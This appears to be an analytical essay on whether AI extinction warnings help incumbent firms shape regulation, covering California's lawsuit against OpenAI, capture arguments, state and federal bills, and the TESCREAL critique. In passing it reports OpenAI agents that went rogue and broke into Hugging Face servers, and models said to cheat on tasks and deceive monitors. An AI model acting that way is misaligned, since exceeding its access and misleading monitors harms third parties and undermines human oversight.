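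Bonta's complaint is full of the language that Gebru objects to. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that it refers to "loss-of-control incidents". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a passage about models that "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But the subject of that sentence is OpenAI, which "developed, trained and evaluated" the models. For Bonta, the agents' deviousness adds to the company's blame, because testing a more devious model without proper monitoring is more reckless. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also links rogue agents to company responsibility, reporting the allegation that OpenAI endangered the public "when its agents went rogue".

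Senator Josh Hawley had made the same connection in September, in a post that Marcus (2026) quoted in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. Hawley wanted to make AI executives "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". Marcus agreed about liability but said it could not replace regulation, because somebody still has to work out how the law applies to AI.

OpenAI's response to the suit resembles what Gebru predicted. A spokesman told Boone that California seemed to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This makes the problem sound like a property of the technology rather than OpenAI's fault. The defence may be unwise, since OpenAI should have foreseen a danger that every laboratory knows about.

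The suit is good evidence that talk of rogue agents need not block a liability claim, and such talk did not deter the eight states that had already sued OpenAI over chatbot harms. But California could still lose, for instance if a judge decides that nuisance law doesn't extend this far. The penalties might also be small for OpenAI. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and California has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000, about the value of the free credits METR used to investigate a single incident. But a court could count far more violations, perhaps one for every customer who relied on a misleading promise. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices and change how it operates, which could cost it much more.

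A weaker form of the responsibility claim could be true even if California wins. Rogue-machine stories might make the public less angry with a company, or lead juries to award less in damages, without preventing anyone from suing. A researcher could test the effect on juries by giving mock jurors the same facts of the Hugging Face story, with or without rogue-machine language, and comparing the damages they award.

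### Protest against "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters, like companies, talk about AI as though it were a single being, and that this strengthens the companies they oppose. The word "AI" covers technologies with little in common. For example, a giant language model and a small statistical program can both help to detect breast cancer in medical images, but the language model uses vastly more energy. Protest placards show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, as if one culprit were behind them all. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, a campaign against that culprit confirms the companies' story that they have created something singular, powerful and autonomous, and draws attention away from the people who made the decisions.

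They cite the Hugging Face break-in as an example, arguing that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of behaviour, when the familiar rules on corporate responsibility, cybersecurity and product safety should have applied. Yet their own footnote on the incident says the agents went online "in order to examine datasets", which gives the agents a purpose and makes the break-in sound harmless. If two scholars who oppose this kind of language use it themselves, it is probably very hard to avoid, and their readers are unlikely to conclude from the footnote that OpenAI was blameless.

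They propose naming the particular system and company, and applying the laws that govern any other business, including those on negligence, consumer protection and deceptive practices. California's suit, filed the same month, largely takes this approach. They also make the more ambitious claim that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word doesn't refer to a single kind of thing. This is too strong, and they report a counterexample themselves. The European Union's AI Act defines AI broadly, but since August 2026 it has required companies to mark AI-generated content, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do so.

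Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure whether protest against AI in general helps the companies, and some of the events they describe suggest otherwise. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all halted the construction of data centres after public opposition, much of it from people who dislike AI as a whole. This hurts an industry that needs the buildings. Luccioni and LaCroix could fairly answer that these campaigns worked because a data centre has an address, an owner and a permit that officials can refuse.

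## How extinction warnings are said to make incumbent firms indispensable to regulation

According to the gatekeeper claim, extinction warnings persuade lawmakers that the most important rules are those on how capable an AI model may become, and lawmakers then depend on incumbent firms to design and run those rules. Few people outside the companies have worked closely with the largest models, which makes such rules much harder to write than a decision on a data centre permit, which a town council can refuse without asking the company's engineers for advice.

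### From a warning to a rulebook

The claim has four steps:

1. People come to see the main danger of AI as technical and in the future, in the form of a system that nobody has built yet and that might escape human control.
2. Only the companies that build the largest models have the staff, computers and access to measure how close such a system is.
3. Lawmakers therefore rely on those companies for advice, or let them write the rules.
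4. The rules apply to future models and leave the companies' present business alone.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told NBC in May 2023 that he would rather let the current companies set reasonable limits, because the technology was too new and too hard for outsiders. "There's no one in the government that can get it right," he said. The Nation quoted his remarks soon afterwards as an example of the industry's contempt for democracy.

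This differs from how industries usually fight regulation. Tobacco companies said their product was harmless and asked governments to leave them alone. According to the gatekeeper claim, an AI company says its product may be lethal, asks for regulation and offers to help draft it. A company that dislikes regulation should oppose almost any binding bill, while a would-be gatekeeper should support rules on the most advanced models and object mainly when lawmakers turn to products already on sale. But a company can follow both strategies at once in different capitals, so it is hard to learn much from a single episode.

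Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on AI policy how companies influence it in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which issues lawmakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of the information that reaches officials. Seven described officials deferring to people of high status, and seven described influence through the media. The gatekeeper claim depends more on agenda-setting, control of information and deference to status than on ordinary lobbying.

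The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favors some goals at the expense of others. Only the last resembles the gatekeeper claim. The interviews record what 17 well-placed people believe about influence, so they can't show whether any particular law would have been different without it.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

Critics usually begin with Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also called for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said he loved his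 current job. When Kennedy asked whether anyone else was qualified, Altman offered to send recommendations.

That exchange illustrates the gatekeeper claim well, but other parts of the hearing don't fit it. Altman did not use extinction to argue for the agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old statement in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and wondered whether he had been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Marcus also wanted a new agency, though he had no large model to protect. Christina Montgomery of IBM, an established company, argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

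Altman also asked the senators to spare small startups and open-source projects, so the cost of licensing would have fallen first on companies like his own. This weakens the claim that he wanted to use licensing to crush small rivals. It doesn't entirely remove the suspicion, because a startup would have needed a licence once it became a serious competitor, which is when incumbents would most want the requirement to apply.

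Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which European lawmakers were then negotiating. He withdrew the threat within two days. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the previous year, arguing in writing that GPT-3, the language model it was then selling, was not in itself a "high-risk" system. That label would have brought much stricter requirements.

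The Nation asked why Altman would threaten to leave if AI was really so dangerous. He may have thought the Act's duties would do nothing about the danger he had in mind. A person can consistently fear a future system and think a particular law is bad. Still, OpenAI welcomed rules on models it had not built and resisted rules on a model it was selling, as one would expect of a company that wanted to be a gatekeeper. Any effect on the law is harder to find, since Congress never created the agency and the final AI Act did put duties on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

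### The United Nations, the White House and OpenAI's limits

On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), four people were due to brief the Council: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, then Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei telling the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

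Three of the four people who briefed the UN Security Council represented companies, and nobody spoke for data labellers or people refused loans by an algorithm. This is good evidence that the companies help to set the agenda. But they weren't united, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Delangue's servers that summer, and Altman was asking governments to take charge. The meeting also produced no rules for the companies to control. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance.

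Six days later, at the White House, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip manufacturer Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor who checks them. A committee of the company's own board reads the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. He planned to consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee it.

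Timnit Gebru has accused AI executives of lobbying for "self-policing", and Trump used similar language as praise. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The accord's text also suggests that it may "over time" make sense to turn its steps into law. If that happens, legislation will be modeled on a scheme that the companies agreed to and run themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

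The accord didn't hurt the companies' present business either. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Trump backed building data centres quickly, despite local objections. Of the events of 2026, this one comes closest to what the critics describe.

How much extinction warnings contributed to this outcome depends on what would have happened without them. If Congress had been about to pass a strict law and the accord removed the pressure to do so, the warnings and the companies' quick response spared the industry that law. But the administration already preferred light regulation, and without the September alarm there might have been no commitments at all. Zuckerberg and Huang, who aren't known for warning of extinction, also signed. Amodei, who is known for such warnings, told reporters that the way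 to address the risks was "still under discussion", which suggests he didn't think the accord had settled the matter.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A laboratory could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

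Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then divides 1 by that mean. If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better predictors score lower, and a perfect one would score 1. A limit on ability would therefore presumably be a score that no laboratory's model may go below until the laboratory has shown it has the right safeguards.

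Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it better at predicting text, so a laboratory could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

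Everyone in this exchange worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI staff proposed the limit and the measure, and Anthropic supplied the data and the objections. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Outsiders learned of their error only because the company told them. This strongly supports the critics' premise that only the builders can measure what they are building, at least when it comes to training.

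The premise is weaker for the capabilities of finished models. The AI Security Institute needed no help from OpenAI to build the Zero Energy network. But it tested the models with their public safeguards switched off, which it probably could not have done without the company's cooperation.

Competition authorities would also normally scrutinize an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, whatever its purpose. If the danger is real, that scrutiny is an obstacle to a useful pact, and a government would need to remove it. Someone who suspects the companies' motives would see the same scrutiny as a reason to insist that a public body set the limits.

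### What AI Now, Stoller and Ringer object to

The AI Now Institute, a research group that Meredith Whittaker co-founded, has made the most thorough case that AI policy serves the largest companies. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in a few firms. Since about 2012, researchers have improved AI mainly by using more data and computing power, and the companies that own both have encouraged this approach. In the institute's view, talk of "artificial general intelligence" then shuts down debate, because it reduces a complicated technical situation to a single future that seems imminent and inevitable, and discourages people from questioning the companies that say they are building it.

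*Artificial Power*'s claim that AI had no profitable uses, or even any in sight, has aged badly, and so has its evidence that AI systems fail at basic tasks. But its main argument is meant to hold "whether or not the technology even works well", and it does. If anything, who controls the technology matters more now that a model can break into a hardened network.

In its programme for action, the AI Now Institute complains that the best-known stories about AI risk concern either existential danger or "technically framed bias", and that both are often remote from people's material lives. The criticism of bias stories applies to some of the AI ethics community's own work. A law requiring companies to test their hiring software for statistical bias could leave lawmakers dependent on the companies' engineers, as extinction warnings are said to do.

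The monopoly critic Matt Stoller made a more aggressive version of the argument on 11 September, the same week as Coxon's thread. He wrote in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) that the executives of the top AI companies have "engineered a slow-motion panic". He points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares, that these companies are probably unprofitable, and that they compete fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models. A company in that position would benefit from rules that kept competitors out. But "engineered" is a claim about intent, and Stoller's evidence here shows only a motive. He also grants that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened.

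When ScheerPost republished the essay on 16 September, its editor's note acknowledged that Amodei had called for slower development and that Altman had described an immediate sale of OpenAI's shares as "ill-advised". This fits poorly with the idea that either man had started a panic to raise money. The note maintained, however, that the companies were still asking to set the rules. That version of Stoller's point does not depend on a deliberate plot, and the White House accord supported it two weeks later.

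Talia Ringer's op-ed for Truthout that month ran under a line about companies that launder responsibility for their tools. That line belongs to the claim about responsibility, but that claim and the one about regulation can reinforce each other. A company that has persuaded people to blame the machine for an accident can also offer to guard it.

### The permitting act and the "backdoor bailout"

In November 2026 several of the same critics turned to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a nearly 500-page bill about building permits. According to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026), it speeds up permits for projects from solar farms and power lines to gas pipelines, narrows environmental reviews, restricts lawsuits, and makes it harder for a president to withdraw a permit. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on 19 November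 and the House 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

Most of the text isn't about AI, but Blum calls it "very much a data center bill", because the shortage of electricity is the biggest obstacle to building data centres. Edwards (2026) explains in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that the act also requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who introduced the bill, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. Another of the four, Sheldon Whitehouse, called it a "whack against an industry run amok" in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting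 bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

The critics saw the bill differently. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) calls it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The statement objects that the bill overrides the few ways states, towns and tribes can hold technology companies to account, and that it speeds up data centres in return for "token" protection for electricity customers. Johnson (2026), in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, compares the bill with a letter from groups he regards as fronts for the data-centre industry, and finds that the bill meets all three of their main demands. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode about the bill from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, complain that voters had just rejected data centres, and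 that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters".

"Token" is a fair word when the sum is compared with the industry's budget, since an extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year and these companies are spending hundreds of billions on construction. The money may matter much more to a household whose electricity bill would otherwise pay for a new power line. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the bill helps the industry, contrary to some supporters' claims, but is not an unqualified gift to it. It also reports that, according to a leaked transcript, opponents planned to tie the bill to data centres within hours of its release. This was a sensible tactic, since 71 percent of Americans told Heatmap's pollsters they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42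 percent a year earlier.

The act is weak evidence for the gatekeeper claim, because the industry got faster construction by promising growth. The act's supporters talked about electricity prices, jobs and how long permits take. The letter that Johnson quotes asks for data centres so that American companies can "lead in artificial intelligence", and the passage he reproduces doesn't mention any danger from AI.

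The same is true of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025. In AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, said the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires". If she is right, the companies captured that policy too, but with arguments about innovation and competition with China. Extinction warnings are at most one of several ways to influence policy, and so far they may not be the most effective.

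Bender and Hanna's complaint about the Democrats would support a different claim, that talks with AI safety groups about superintelligence are a kind of distraction. The talks may give politicians an easy way to look tough on the industry before they vote to speed up data centres. To establish this, someone would have to show that Democrats who took part in such talks were more likely to vote for the bill than those who did not. Most House Democrats voted against the bill.

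### Rules that don't need the companies' expertise

In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, Whittaker told an interviewer that efforts to regulate AI risked, in the words of the interviewer's Malay Mail article, "being overly influenced by the tech industry itself." She preferred privacy laws, which would deprive companies of the data they need for ever more powerful models. She thought meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm, and pointed to Hollywood's writers and actors, whose unions were demanding limits on AI at work.

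AI Now's proposals on data centres follow similar reasoning. The institute advises towns to use zoning and noise rules to control where companies build. For federal land, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that Congress require renewable electricity at every hour, ban diesel backup generators and require companies to make payments in place of the local taxes they avoid. It also proposes that Congress supervise federal loans and grants for data centres. Competition law is another option, and *Artificial Power* cites the rulings that Google holds illegal monopolies as proof that the government can win such cases. Gebru and others would add liability for harm caused by AI products.

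Officials can apply all of these rules without knowing how close anyone is to superintelligence. A council can measure noise with a cheap instrument, and a judge can decide whether Google has abused a monopoly without understanding how a language model works. This is an advantage over a scheme that depends on the companies' own figures.

The disadvantage of such rules is that they address the danger of extinction only by slowing the industry down. Enforcing a noise limit doesn't involve testing whether a model can break into a power station. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI capability to better algorithms, which may limit how much restricting data centres would slow AI. He still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the restrictions would probably have some effect. People who take extinction seriously may well want both sets of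 rules. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows that someone can accept the warnings without wanting companies to run the response.

These alternatives work best when states and towns can adopt them, so critics closely watch federal bills that would override state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a national AI law. Issue One's *Concerning New AI Bill Would Harm Our Children and Democracy* called it a "free pass" for AI companies, because it would stop states from regulating AI without offering strong federal protection instead. According to Live in the Future, the consumer group Public Citizen counted eight present harms that the 269-page draft left out, including discrimination in hiring and housing, consumer fraud and sexual deepfakes. In a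 statement that the Economic Policy Institute published, unions and other groups asked for federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling".

A law that ignored those eight harms and kept states from dealing with them would closely fit the last step of the gatekeeper claim. But the draft didn't become law, and the idea of overriding the states has since lost support. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of the three main federal proposals in early December, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws.

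### California's two bills

If incumbent firms use extinction warnings to obtain rules that suit them, they should have welcomed California's SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

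OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for large changes, and legislators accepted many of them, dropping a planned state regulator and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported the bill.

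Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Critics of extinction talk make much the same complaint about rules on future models, and Newsom used it to block a bill that most of the incumbents wanted vetoed. Arguments about present harms can therefore also benefit large technology companies, regardless of what the people who first made them intended.

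A defender of the gatekeeper claim could answer that companies want to control regulation themselves and opposed SB 1047 because they hadn't written it. This is plausible for OpenAI, which repeatedly called for federal rules. But if supporting a bill counts as capture, and opposing it only means that the companies haven't captured it yet, nothing they do could count against the claim.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a better test because it required much less. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives companies a lot of discretion, since each writes its own plan and does its own testing, and most of the leading ones had already published something similar. A company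 that wanted to be a gatekeeper would therefore have had good reason to welcome the law.

Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 53, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The claim that AI companies use extinction warnings to become gatekeepers of regulation therefore fits Anthropic's conduct better than that of the industry as a whole. Soon after Newsom signed the bill, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. But a company that sincerely wanted a modest safety law, and thought this one was better than nothing, would also have supported the bill.

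Kaplan's disclosure also affects SB 53, because the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If California counts operations as Anthropic does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Legislators chose the number in good faith as a simple way to identify the most powerful systems, but better algorithms made it a poor guide within about a year, and only the companies could see this happening.

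### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government restricted a leading AI company's products without its consent. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which officials would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

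Anthropic had warned about extreme risks more persistently than any of its main competitors. If that was a strategy for making itself indispensable to regulators, it had failed badly by June, when the company lost its best products for 19 days. A company that keeps telling a government its technology could be catastrophic may lead officials to believe it and act. Part of Altman's 2023 proposal had also taken effect, in a form that restricted his own company's new model.

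The longer-term effect could still favour the incumbents. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing models. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests officials use, who designed them or how much the companies advised. The Civil Aeronautics Board also had power over the airlines, but it still protected the established ones. A secret licensing system with few specialists of its own would be easier for companies to capture than the Board was.

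### Intent and effect, case by case

The cases differ most in who does the measuring and who can enforce the result.

| Case | Who wrote the terms | Who measures | Who can enforce them | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | Altman, for Congress to adopt | A new agency and independent auditors | The agency, which Congress never created | Intent, weakly, when combined with OpenAI's lobbying in Europe |
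| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | California legislators, with changes from Anthropic | Developers and outside auditors | California's attorney general | Neither; most incumbents opposed it |
| SB 53, 2025 | California legislators | Developers | California's attorney general | Effect, in part; intent only for Anthropic, and weakly |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Federal government | Undisclosed | Commerce Department | Neither so far |
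| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Nobody; it produced no rules | Nobody | Nobody | Effect, on the agenda only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Agreed between Trump and the companies | Companies and their external auditors | Company boards; no legal force | Effect, strongly |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | OpenAI | Laboratories | Nobody yet | Effect, if laboratories adopt them |
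| BAAJA, December 2026 | Four senators | Federal regulators | Federal regulators and courts | Neither; extinction played little part |

None of these cases includes direct evidence of intent, such as an incriminating memo. The companies have also disagreed too much for a common plan to be likely. They took opposite sides on SB 53, and Anthropic criticized OpenAI's proposal within four days.

The argument is stronger as a claim about the warnings' effects than about intent, because it doesn't require the companies to have planned the outcome. In September 2026, frightened officials turned to the company leaders because they seemed to understand the danger. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside the industry. The AI Security Institute shows that a government can do some of this, since its staff didn't need OpenAI to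 explain the Zero Energy results.

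## The claim that shared ideology and funding tie extinction warnings to the industry

Incumbent firms can benefit from extinction warnings without having planned them, but critics still have to explain why so many people issue them, including people with nothing obvious to gain. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres point to these people's beliefs and funding. In their account, many of them belong to a few overlapping movements that have long expected superintelligent machines. Rich members of these movements have funded AI safety research and policy advisers, and have partly funded OpenAI and Anthropic. A young researcher who learned these ideas from friends, lives on a grant from one such donor and hopes for a job at Anthropic can repeat the warnings without being told to.

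Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, argues that technology industrialists use claims about rogue AI to hide their "true reactionary aims". This is hard to reconcile with the case of Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested shares to issue his warning and more likely acted out of belief. According to Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Coxon spent his formative years in London's "rationalist" subculture, one of the movements Gebru and Torres refer to.

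### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who defines it as using evidence and reasoning to work out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources". An effective altruist might put all of a $5,000 donation towards malaria nets rather than a museum, after calculating that the nets will probably save a child's life and the museum donation won't.

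Longtermism, as MacAskill defines it, holds that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". It developed within effective altruism and leads some members of that movement to focus on preventing extinction. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published the best-known version of the calculation behind this focus in 2013. He supposed that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Torres, a former longtermist, objects that this kind of reasoning can justify neglecting or even harming people who are alive now.

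The objection has some force against Bostrom's calculation, but much less against the warnings of 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If he is right, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is over 800 million, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They had set out to write about the influence of eugenics on the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task. Torres recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they kept having to list the same movements after the same names, so they used an acronym to save space. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had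 taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, which began around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | A machine that improves itself will soon leave human intelligence far behind |
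| Cosmism (modern) | People or their successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better; the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded this community |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a moral priority |

Gebru and Torres link AGI to eugenics through transhumanism. They divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. The first began with Francis Galton, who wanted people with traits he admired to have more children and people he considered unfit to have fewer. Some eugenicists of that period also developed the idea of transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The second wave came with genetic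 engineering, which seemed to offer "improvements" within a single generation. Modern transhumanists took up that hope and extended it to computers. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI in a 2007 book, wanted machines that would lead to beings beyond humanity. Gebru told Truthdig that she had expected a subtle connection to eugenics but found a direct one.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices survived, citing the movements' preoccupation with IQ and their members' approving references to Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Their argument has some basis for some leading figures. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. But the history is a poor fit for others who warn of extinction, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who gave the warnings most of their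 scientific credibility. Both came from ordinary research on neural networks and publicly changed their minds about the risk in 2023.

The part of the paper most relevant to technology companies explains how the same beliefs can produce both the wish to build AGI and the fear of it. Someone might believe that a superintelligent machine is inevitable, and that it will solve every human problem if its makers give it the right values but destroy humanity if they don't. That person has a strong reason to build it before somebody less careful does. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies the paper to anti-Blackness in AI safety, the threat of apocalypse doesn't stop these people from developing AGI but "animates their quest to develop it first". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) likewise finds that longtermism can lead people either to criticise the technology or to treat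 building it as a necessity.

The history of the companies supports this. Yudkowsky has spent most of his adult life warning about superintelligence, yet he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, as James Ball (2025) recounts in *The end is nigh*. Sam Altman has written that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough. Fear of AI therefore played a part in creating three of the leading laboratories, and this didn't require anyone to be insincere.

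Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. They say in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system with a specific use against standard principles but can't properly test one whose uses are undefined. Government testers have since measured particular abilities of general models, such as hacking, but they still can't list everything such a model might do, so most of the argument still holds.

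### One movement or several

Brennan makes the most detailed objection to the acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, though Brennan agrees that the term can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that won't wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. Both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because they all believe in elections and free speech.

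Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as a single creed, as if anyone who held one of the seven ideas held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of these movements. Brennan also doubts that philosophy is the real source of the disagreement. People who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future generations.

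At the Truthdig event, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That difference matters a great deal to the argument that extinction warnings serve technology companies, because it determines who issues the warnings, though it may matter little to the study of Silicon Valley's ideas. Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", according to Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes a passage in which he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been slowed down, "a form of murder". If the same beliefs lead Yudkowsky to warn of extinction and Andreessen to denounce such warnings, the beliefs alone don't explain why anyone warns.

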